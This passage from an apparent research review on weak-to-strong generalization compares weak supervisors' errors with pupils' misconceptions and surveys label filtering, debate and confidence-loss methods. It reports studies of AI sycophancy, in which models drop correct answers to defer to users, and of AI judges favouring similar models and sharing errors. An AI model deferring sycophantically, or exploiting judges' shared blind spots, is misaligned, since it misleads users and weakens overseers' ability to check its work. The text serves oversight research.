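Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked seven language models to play a pupil who had given a particular wrong answer to a mathematics problem, without telling them which misconception had led to it. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will say that 82 − 25 is 63, when the right answer is 57. In one version of the test, the models first had to explain the wrong answer. Several, particularly the stronger ones, gave coherent reasoning that fitted the pupil's misconception, as graded by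 another language model.

The models then received one of three kinds of feedback. It addressed the misconception, addressed a different misconception, or only said that the answer was wrong. A pupil who really held the misconception should change to the right answer mainly after the first kind. Do and colleagues therefore took the share of right answers after the first kind and subtracted the average share after the other two. These are the results for three of the models on arithmetic problems, without the step of explaining the answer first:

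| Model | Right after feedback on the misconception | Right after feedback on a different one | Right after "that's wrong" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The strongest models nearly always gave the right answer, whatever feedback they received, so they had apparently stopped simulating the pupil and solved the problem themselves. A realistic simulation wouldn't score 1, because some real pupils would also find their mistake after hearing only that they were wrong. But the models could evidently explain a misconception without holding it.

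This study shows that a model can work out the reasoning behind a person's error and still have the right answer available. A system that predicts its judge would need to do both. Because the prompt supplied the wrong answers, the study doesn't show that the models had learned an error from anyone.

Training can also give a model a misconception. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, first taught three small models to solve at least 90 percent of a set of linear equations. They then trained the models on solutions that all contained the same misconception, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket. For example, the equation

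5*x* = 2(*x* + 6)

becomes 5*x* = 2*x* + 12, so *x* is 4. A pupil with this misconception writes 5*x* = 2*x* + 6 and gets 2.

When the training solutions included every step, the models learned to reproduce many of the misconceptions more than 90 percent of the time. The models could solve the equations before this training, so these errors were transmitted. The models also got worse at equations where the misconception couldn't arise, but adding some correct solutions to the training data largely prevented this.

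Models trained on ten misconceptions at once, without the extra correct solutions, learned to reproduce the misconceptions, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93 to 98 percent. The same model can therefore learn both the right method and a pupil's wrong one, and use either.

Training on final answers alone had much less effect. Even with 1,600 examples of a misconception, the models gave the answer that follows from it less than 30 percent of the time. This suggests that a supervisor who supplies only answers may pass on fewer misconceptions than one who writes out full solutions, at least on problems with several steps. However, the models also had to answer without writing out any steps, so some of their failures to give the misconception's answer may have come from the difficulty of doing the algebra all at once.

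### Misconceptions learned from human text

A model can also share a misconception with a human supervisor before the supervisor has labelled anything. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94 percent of a sample truthfully.

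Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

The scoring exaggerated this trend, because uninformative answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful and larger models gave fewer of them. Lin and colleagues had also tested just over half of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which made the test especially hard for that model. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between fixed answers and couldn't avoid the question. They did better than smaller models on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions. Larger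 models most likely did worse on the original questions because they had learned more of what people write, including the superstitions.

In relation to a later supervisor, these errors are shared, and collecting more unlabelled questions wouldn't reveal them.

The TruthfulQA results are out of date. Newer models are trained much more to give accurate answers, and *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people believe such myths more than language models do. A well-known myth may be one of the easier errors to remove, because many texts explain why it is false.

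Reasoning errors seem to last longer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models made similar mistakes on everyday reasoning problems, and that these were remarkably consistent across models. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and wording, one model, Gemma-4-12B, matched individual people's answers about as closely as people matched one another's. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), models' errors on puzzles fell into much the same categories as people's, but order affected models less strongly and less consistently than it affected people.

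These studies also suggest that models and people share errors, since nobody had trained the models on the participants' answers. However, two errors in the same category can be different answers. The similarity might come from training on human text, or from problems that mislead anyone who relies on familiar patterns.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Overseers increasingly use one AI model to judge or train another, which works less well if the two share errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

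similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the questions, and both would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 1.3 percent. They would therefore be expected to agree on about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also counts differences in confidence.

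Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67 percent from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama got 51 percent right on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark it as correct, which could explain much of this preference.

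Strong models also gained more from weak labels when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Much of this came from differences in accuracy, and the correlation fell to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and strong model. A supervisor can correct some of the strong model's errors if it errs on different questions.

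In the same experiment, Goel and colleagues counted copied errors unusually directly by comparing the strong model trained on weak labels with a copy trained on clean ones.

| Questions | Share that the weakly trained model got right |
|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, clean-label copy right | 71.9% |
| Supervisor right, clean-label copy wrong | 42.2% |

Each question had two possible answers, so in the first row the model repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28.1 percent. Training on clean labels would have prevented these errors. The strong model probably learned most of them from the supervisor, although it may have made some before any training. The training method gave extra weight to the model's own confident answers, so ordinary training might have passed on more errors. In the second row, the supervisor also taught the model some right answers that it didn't give after training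 on clean labels.

Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Faulty answer keys might explain part of it. The study can't show what made the models similar, because the researchers didn't vary their training.

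This trend doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Burns and colleagues that larger models match fewer of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues compared strong models with much weaker supervisors, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. A strong model could well reject a small model's errors and still share many with another strong model.

### Taking the user's word for it

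A language model can also give up a right answer during a conversation, without further training. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model goes along with a user's mistaken view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 percent of cases after the user disagreed.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, so training on those ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that much of this behaviour is instead a general tendency to use any information in the prompt.

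One study tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally. It then added a statement in favour of a tempting wrong answer and varied who made it. The models often adopted the wrong answer, more often when the statement came from a user than from a neutral third party, but much more often when it came from an apparently reliable source. The higher the source's stated accuracy, the more often the models followed it. When a user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

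To test whether an audience mattered, Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's mistaken view had about the same effect in both cases. In Asch's experiment, by contrast, people conformed much less when they could answer privately. The models' behaviour looks more like deference to someone who may know better. However, both sets of instructions said that only correctness counted, which may have left the models little reason to please the user.

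This is fairly clear evidence of deference, because the same model answers correctly once the statement is removed. It is less clear that the deference is always a mistake, since a model that is only slightly confident in its answer may have good reason to trust the user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures conformity against the model's own uncertainty. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets models answer "uncertain", which helps distinguish models that abandon a right answer from models that never had one.

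Models may also fail to check what a user takes for granted, much as people overlook errors in a story despite knowing the facts. *XYBench* (2026) tests how models respond to requests based on a misconception. Adding a line asking the model to correct any misconceptions raised the share it identified by 6 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of requests. So the models must have been able to identify some of the misconceptions they had missed. But on one set they were still up to 22 points behind people, and they may not have known enough to recognise the rest.

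In all of these tests, the user's error was in the prompt and training didn't change the model, so they don't show that a model will carry the error into later conversations. But training can teach a model to repeat opinions stated in the prompt, as it did when Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer in every question.

Making models less deferential can make them harder to correct. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 carefully chosen weights to zero in each of two small open models, which made the models less likely to adopt a user's mistaken view but also less likely to accept a right answer from a reliable source. Among larger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed in a similar way. When half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of those from users and 27 percent of those from a more credible source, while Sonnet 5 adopted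 78 percent and 98 percent.

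## Can the supervisor's errors be found or reduced before training?

An overseer can give a strong model fewer errors to copy by correcting the weak labels before training or leaving out the doubtful ones. Several methods for this resemble what good teachers do. The resemblance is useful only if a method works for the same reason as the classroom practice, because experience with pupils would then help predict when the method will fail.

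### Knowing where errors are likely

A teacher who can predict her pupils' misconceptions can plan a lesson around them, which may be why pupils in Sadler and Sonnert's study learned more from such teachers.

The closest counterpart in training is a trust function, which predicts whether a weak supervisor's label is right. To build one, Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the supervisor questions with known answers and record the activations in its last layer as it finishes each answer. They train a small neural network to distinguish the activations for right answers from those for wrong ones. When the supervisor labels new questions, the network scores each label from 0 to 1, and the strong model trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

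In the OLMo2 experiment, each copy of the 13B model was trained on the same number of labels, and the 1B model produced the weak labels.

| Labels used to train OLMo2-13B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Weak labels the supervisor was most confident in | 75.1% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% |
| Clean labels | 81.2% |

Filtering reduced the performance drop caused by weak labels from 6.5 points to 0.3. The supervisor's confidence was much less useful than its activations for finding wrong labels, perhaps because it was also confident about many of its errors.

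These figures may overstate how well the method works. The researchers trained the trust function on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and applied it to five other sets. A useless trust function would score 50 percent in the middle column of the table below.

| Question set | Chance that a right label outscores a wrong one | Share of kept labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 100% | 100% |
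| ARC, easy questions | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| ARC, harder questions | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| SciQ | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Social IQA | 68.9% | 75.5% |

Almost perfect prediction is surprising, and overlap between the datasets may explain it. The usual training split of MMLU, which has about 100,000 questions, includes questions taken from ARC and OpenBookQA. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues used that split, the trust function had already been trained on the right answers to some of the questions whose labels it later evaluated. The results on SciQ and Social IQA probably give a better idea of how well it works on new questions.

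A test in mathematics avoids this problem. The researchers trained a trust function on grade-school word problems and used it to pick 500 of the labels that Gemma3-1B had given to about 7,500 competition problems. They then trained Llama3.1-8B on those 500 with reinforcement learning. Llama scored 45.8 percent before this training. Randomly chosen weak labels lowered its score to 43.0 percent, while the filtered ones raised it to 51.1 percent, close to the 51.7 percent it reached with clean labels.

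Filtering can help even when many wrong labels get through. On a harder set of competition problems, about 31 percent of the Qwen3-1.7B labels that the trust function kept were wrong. Qwen3-4B still scored 22.0 percent after training on the filtered labels, compared with 19.6 percent with unfiltered labels and 22.9 percent with clean ones. The remaining errors may have done little harm because few of Qwen3-4B's own attempts reached the same wrong answers.

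The method's main drawback is that it needs labelled data from a related task. For chess puzzles, a trust function trained on 100 labelled examples ranked a right label above a wrong one 76 percent of the time. This rose to 84 percent with 1,000 examples and 96 percent with 50,000. The two tasks must also have the same format. A trust function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions ranked the right label higher only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

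An overseer must also decide how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues counted how many of the supervisor's labels were right and kept that number, up to 2,000 per set. A real overseer couldn't do this without clean labels for the whole set, but she could check a sample. Suppose she checks 500 labels that score above some threshold and finds that 4 percent are wrong. By a standard inequality, she can be 95 percent confident that the true share is at most

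0.04 + √(ln 20 / (2 × 500)) ≈ 0.095.

(If she tries many thresholds and picks the best, she needs a wider margin.) In the researchers' demonstration, keeping the error rate below 10 percent this way meant discarding 84 percent of the labels.

Trust functions and skilled teachers both predict errors, but they work differently. A teacher predicts her pupils' errors and takes more care over those questions, whereas a trust function predicts the supervisor's errors so that the overseer can drop the questions affected. Dropping them can stop the strong model from learning the supervisor's errors, but it does nothing about errors the strong model already makes. It's also unclear how well trust functions detect misconceptions, because the published scores don't separate misconceptions from lapses and guesses. A trust function might learn to recognise a misconception that came up often in the labelled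 data. Otherwise it might miss the misconception, because the supervisor's activations may look much the same as when it knows the answer.

### Teaching only what the teacher knows well

A teacher who is unsure what causes the tides could teach the phases of the Moon well and leave the tides to a textbook. She would pass on fewer errors, but her pupils would learn about the tides only if they read the textbook.

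In training, the equivalent is to use only questions that are easy enough for people to label correctly, and hope that the model also improves on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly with Llama-2-70b. They measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps, and calculated

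(score after easy questions − score before) / (score after hard questions − score before),

always testing on hard questions. If a model scored 50 percent before training, 60 after hard questions and 58 after easy ones, the result would be 8/10, or 80 percent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' alternative to PGR works in the same way.

Easy questions usually gave 70 to 100 percent of the benefit of hard ones, but the benefit shrank when the gap in difficulty was very large. On college science and mathematics, eighth-grade science examples gave 74 percent of the benefit of college examples, and third-grade science examples gave 57 percent.

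Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones, because people make more mistakes on hard questions. Hase and colleagues added errors to the labels, assuming that hard questions have twice the error rate of easy ones. Once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones were wrong, the model did better on college questions when trained on easy high-school questions than when trained on the hard set.

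The method works because the models had already learned the harder material, which most pupils haven't. Some of the models saw only ten examples in a prompt, and ten third-grade questions can't teach anyone college physics. The models must have learned the physics in their original training, and the examples prompted them to use it. The closest human case is probably a pupil who has read ahead in the textbook and needs only a little encouragement. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

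Supervisors can get easy questions wrong too. Most people, for example, are wrong about what causes the seasons, a topic taught in elementary school. Hase and colleagues used easy questions with reliable labels, so their results don't show what happens when a supervisor is confidently wrong about something that looks easy.

A later paper, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), warns that simply removing wrong labels can leave out difficult questions and lower the quality of the question set, so that the strong model does worse on hard problems. The chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues give mixed evidence. Their trust function favoured easier puzzles. After filtering, 93 percent of OLMo2-1B's labels were right, but OLMo2-13B solved only 41.5 percent of the test puzzles after training on them, compared with 54.5 percent after training on clean labels.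 The 7 percent of labels that were wrong could hardly explain such a large gap, so the choice of puzzles probably mattered. But Qwen3-14B solved 44.1 percent after training on filtered labels from Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 39.9 percent after training on clean ones. The clean labels covered a normal mix of puzzles, so the easier selection may have helped this model.

### Keeping the model's own answers

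An overseer can use the strong model's own answer as the label for a question that the supervisor may get wrong, instead of dropping the question. A teacher does something similar when she accepts a well-informed pupil's answer instead of correcting it.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. They have it answer questions from ARC, whose answers are known, and mark each question according to whether the model got it right. The model then learns to predict these marks from the question alone. On new questions, it trains on its own answer if the estimated probability is above 0.8, and otherwise on an adjusted version of the weak supervisor's label.

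The adjustment moves each weak label slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels of similar questions.

The labels here are probabilities. If the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.53 and the average for similar questions is 0.1, the new label is 0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.487, which slightly favours "incorrect". The adjustment can reverse a label only if the original is between about 0.44 and 0.56, so it can't correct an error the supervisor is confident about.

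When Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B, the full method raised Qwen-14B's accuracy by about 2.5 points over ordinary weak labels on each of three question sets, but left it 2.8 to 6.5 points below its accuracy with clean labels. Even when Qwen-14B trained on every weak label, learning to estimate its own knowledge raised its accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points, apparently because the extra clean data from ARC helped in itself. Choosing and adjusting the labels added another 0.6 to 1.6 points.

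The method also depends on the model's estimates of its own knowledge, which did not carry over well to every subject. After training on ARC's science questions, these estimates ranked a question the model could answer above one it couldn't 89 percent of the time on SciQ, another science set, but only 48 percent of the time on mathematical word problems, slightly worse than chance. This contradicts Lang, Huang and Li's description of the estimates as generalising to mathematics.

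Choosing between labels resembles the rule for sensible deference, in which a learner should keep her own answer when she is more likely to be right than her teacher. In that respect, the classroom and training versions share a mechanism. But under that rule, the right threshold depends on the supervisor's accuracy. If the estimates were accurate and the supervisor equally reliable on every question, the threshold should be about 0.84 for a supervisor that is right 84 percent of the time and 0.65 for one that is right 65 percent of the time. The researchers used 0.8 throughout, although they had supervisors close to both levels.

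Keeping the model's answer instead of the supervisor's label helps when the model is right and the label is wrong. But it can also preserve a misconception that the label would have corrected, if the model is usually right about similar questions and gives the misconception a high score.

### Consulting several teachers

A pupil who asks three teachers the same question can discount an answer that only one of them gives. This helps when the teachers make different mistakes. Comparing the answers of several weak supervisors works the same way and has the same main weakness, which is that it misses errors they share.

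Suppose three supervisors each answer 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, a shared misconception makes all three wrong on the same ten questions, and their remaining errors are independent.

| Out of 100 questions, on average | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| All three agree | 52.0 | 73.3 |
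| All three agree on the wrong answer | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 98% | 86% |

An overseer who doesn't know about the misconception would see the supervisors agree more often and might think they are more reliable. If she kept only unanimous labels, she would discard many of their other errors but keep all ten that come from the misconception. Those ten would make up 14 percent of her training data, compared with 10 percent if she had used one supervisor and kept every label. However many supervisors with the same misconception she added, the majority could never be right on more than 90 questions.

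Filtering by agreement has had mixed results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept only the labels on which two weak supervisors agreed. This raised OLMo2-13B's accuracy from 74.7 to 76.7 percent, but three of the four larger Qwen3 models each did about one point worse than with randomly chosen weak labels. One possible reason is that the supervisors shared errors. Another is that supervisors agree most often on easy questions, which may teach a strong model little.

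Other methods combine the supervisors' answers instead of discarding some of them. *EnsemW2S* (2025), for example, combines weak language models at each word or part of a word to produce a single answer.

Li and Cai give an exact condition for when another supervisor can help, at least for the simple models in their theory. What matters is the part of each supervisor's error that the strong model would learn. Let *a* be that part for the best mix of the existing supervisors, and *b* the same for the new one. Adding the new supervisor helps only if

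average of *a* × *b* < average of *a*².

Suppose the average of *a*² is 4. A new supervisor with a squared error of 9 seems much worse, but it still helps if its errors are unrelated to the existing ones, because the average of *a* × *b* is then 0. The best mix in that case has a squared error of 1/(1/4 + 1/9), or about 2.8. A new supervisor that makes all the existing errors and adds some independent ones can't help, because the average of *a* × *b* is then 4. An overseer should therefore look for supervisors that make different errors, even if they are less accurate, although she can't calculate either average without clean labels.

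Checking whether judges agree across similar questions can miss errors that all the judges share. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses several automatic judges to label individual steps of biological reasoning. It scores the agreement on each step as 1 minus the variance of the judges' verdicts, with "right" coded as 1 and "wrong" as 0. If four of five judges agree, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the score is 0.84. It also averages this score over the 20 most similar steps to find areas where the judges usually agree. But if all the judges have the same misconception about a gene, they may agree on every step that involves it, and both scores would be 1.

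Chan and colleagues have some protection against this because they tell every judge the true final answer or have the judge check whether a step leads to it. The answer comes from outside the group, so it can expose an error that all the judges share. Many oversight tasks have no such answer available.

### Letting models argue before the supervisor decides

A debate supplies reasons as well as answers, as peer discussion does among pupils, whereas a vote shows only which answer each supervisor prefers. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) used debate to produce weak labels. Two models argued for opposite answers, and a weak model read their arguments and chose one.

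*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) combined debate with several supervisors. For each question, two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers over three turns. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen-7B on clean labels, with the debates included in the questions, used it to label a second set of questions, and trained Qwen-14B on those labels. The full method used four copies of Qwen-7B, each reading different debates, and averaged their answers.

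| Accuracy | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without debate | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Strong model trained by that supervisor | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| One supervisor with debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Four supervisors reading the same debate | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Four supervisors reading different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Clean labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

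(All but the first row give the accuracy of the strong model.) Debate with one supervisor added only 0.2 points. Using four supervisors helped mainly when they read different debates, as expected if copies that read the same text make many of the same errors. The paper also reports a PGR of 70 percent for predicting which chatbot response people prefer, but this means very little because every model scored between 48.8 and 50.8 percent on that two-choice task, roughly the same as guessing.

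The debates could be poor. In the paper's example, one copy argues that electromagnets can't lift scrap iron because they are only used to hold and manipulate it. The other denies this and repeats that they are used for lifting. Lang, Huang and Li say that such replies convincingly expose false claims, but a supervisor that didn't already know about electromagnets would learn little from this reply.

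Better debaters seem to help the judge more, under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its solution. Another copy of the model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, measured by an average score for recognising right and wrong solutions.

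| Debaters | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to show that these conditions explain the difference, and the successful pairs also had more capable models in general.

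Most of the improvement came from the judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This could help in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for it, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on the verdicts.

They also found that one criticism worked as well as a longer exchange. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which did train a model on a judge's verdicts, found that a longer exchange could help a weak judge. A judge that was prevented from reasoning at length made better decisions after reading a criticism, and better ones still after also reading the first model's reply. The trained model's accuracy improved in the same order. With an unrestricted judge, the reply made no difference.

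Debate and peer discussion plausibly work in the same way, by giving someone who is wrong a reason to reconsider, which she can check for herself. But in an earlier set of tests, Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own positions and found that debate did worse than hearing from one side in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible. Peer discussion can fail in a similar way when, for example, three pupils all think that candle wax only melts.

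Assigning the debaters opposite answers, as Lang, Huang and Li did, guarantees that one of them argues for the right answer, provided it is among the options. But a model that shares the misconception may defend the right answer badly.

### Stating and refuting an error

A developer can put the refutation texts that help pupils into a model's training data, but they may affect a model quite differently.

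A language model learns from a text by getting better at predicting each word. Suppose the text reads: "Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. In fact, the Earth is closest in January." Training makes both sentences more probable, including the false claim. The model should also learn that a correction follows, but a later question about the seasons may not contain the words "many people think". To answer it correctly, the model must have learned that the claim is false, as well as how a text about it usually continues. Developers could reduce the risk that the model repeats the claim by leaving the claim in the text but training the model to predict only the correction.

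The debate experiment by Lang, Huang and Li comes fairly close to training on refuted errors. The weak supervisor read an argument for a wrong answer and a reply to it, and learned to give the right answer. But it was given a debate on every question, including those it labelled later, so the results don't show whether it would reject the same false claims without a debate, or whether it had learned some of them.

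In the equation experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, models learned both a misconception and the correct method. The training solutions didn't refute the misconception, but a model trained on refutations might also keep both ideas, and a question's wording might then determine which one it gives. People also seem to keep their old ideas and override them, but similar behaviour in a model wouldn't show that it was doing the same thing.

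Researchers could test whether a model learns the correction or the falsehood by training one copy on refutations, a second on the correct statements alone and a third on the false claims alone, and leaving a fourth untouched. They could then test all four with reworded questions about the claims and with larger problems that depend on them. If the copy trained on refutations repeated the false claims more often than the untouched copy, it would have learned some of the falsehoods. If it answered more accurately than the copy trained on correct statements, stating the error would have helped. The test should include some errors that the untouched copy already makes, because refutation texts correct misconceptions that people already have.

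## Can a model be trained to disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use trust functions to remove doubtful labels before training. An overseer can also keep the labels and change how the strong model learns from them. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model towards every label, even when the model was already sure of a different, correct answer. Several newer methods give the model's own answers some weight, which helps only if those answers tend to be better than the labels they replace.

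### Mixing the label with the model's own answer

Training adjusts a model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how far its answers are from their targets. In ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, the target is the probability that the supervisor gave to each answer. Burns and colleagues tried an auxiliary confidence loss, in which the target is

target = (1 − *a*) × weak label + *a* × the model's hardened answer.

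The hardened answer is the model's current answer rounded to 0 or 1, and *a* sets how much it counts.

Suppose the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, so it favours the wrong one, while the model gives the right answer 0.8. The model's 0.8 rounds to 1, so the target for the right answer is 0.3(1 − *a*) + *a*, or 0.3 + 0.7*a*. The target is above 0.5, favouring the right answer, when *a* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. When *a* is 0.5, the target is 0.65, so training lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change its choice. When *a* is 0.75, the target is 0.825, so training raises the model's confidence slightly.

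Now suppose the supervisor is right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.7, while the model gives it only 0.2. The model's probability rounds to 0, so the target is 0.7(1 − *a*).

| *a* | Target for the right answer when only the model is right | Target for the right answer when only the supervisor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
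| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.175 |

Ordinary training would have corrected the model's mistake in the last column. With *a* at 0.75, the model instead becomes more confident in the mistake, because the formula treats disagreement with the supervisor the same whether the model is right or wrong.

Once *a* is above 0.5, the target favours the model's answer over the supervisor's, even when the supervisor is completely certain. The model can still learn from the supervisor's labels because Burns and colleagues start with *a* at 0 and raise it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. The labels therefore have most of their influence early, which makes sense if models tend to absorb their supervisors' errors late in training.

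Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of the answers in each batch become 1, rather than fixing it at 0.5. This suits their tasks because about half of the statements in them are true. If only one computer command in 100 were malicious, the same rule would mark about half of all commands as malicious. For unbalanced data, they suggest setting the threshold from the supervisor's predictions, but a supervisor that misjudges how common malicious commands are would pass that error on.

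### Large gains with a large gap

With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the 22 language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. Burns and colleagues had chosen its settings using smaller models and eight of the tasks, so they hadn't tuned it to the largest model. But while developing their methods, they repeatedly checked them against clean labels, which a real overseer might not have.

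The strong model also agreed with fewer of its supervisor's errors. In a handful of cases, its answers matched the correct labels more often than they matched the supervisor's labels. It lost less accuracy late in training. When the gap between the two models was large, stopping when accuracy on the correct labels peaked, rather than when agreement with the weak labels peaked, added only about 5 percentage points to PGR, compared with about 15 under ordinary training.

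The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller strong models, and it sometimes hurt performance when the two models were close in size. One would expect this from the example, because a strong model that is only a little better than its supervisor will be wrong in many of their disagreements, and the loss preserves those errors too.

It also needs questions with only a few possible answers, so it doesn't suit chess, where the model has to write out a move. For chess, Burns and colleagues instead used a chain of models, in which each model's answers trained a slightly larger one, up to the strong model. This raised PGR, especially for the largest strong models. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

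### Weaker results with smaller models

EleutherAI tried the confidence loss with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the strong model. The loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. If it made no difference, a result at least this good would occur about 1 percent of the time. But EleutherAI's statistical tests, which also took the size of the differences into account, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, neither significant. The differences on the other five datasets must have been among the larger ones.

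This is consistent with the original result. EleutherAI estimates that the loss also improved Burns and colleagues' own models of about these sizes only slightly. Their large gains came with a much larger gap between supervisor and strong model, and few research groups outside the big companies could have reproduced that gap.

EleutherAI's other methods didn't consistently help. In one, the strong model learned from the weak labels and then relabelled its own training questions, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. In others, EleutherAI applied a simple classifier to the strong model's activations, then either dropped the tenth of the labels that the classifier disagreed with most or replaced all the labels with the classifier's predictions. Training only on questions the model was unsure about didn't clearly help either. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring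 out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. If so, most of the remaining errors would come from gaps in the model's knowledge, and no loss function could make it correctly disagree with the weak labels in those cases.

### Reversing the measure of disagreement

Ordinary training can be described as reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the label to the model, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It isn't symmetrical, so one can also reduce the divergence in the other direction:

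ordinary: sum of label × log(label / model)

reversed: sum of model × log(model / label).

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for reversed KL divergence in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. Ordinary KL heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to an answer to which the supervisor gives some, so the model has to spread its probability across answers as the supervisor does. Reversed KL lets the model concentrate on the supervisor's main answer and ignore the rest, which may be mostly noise.

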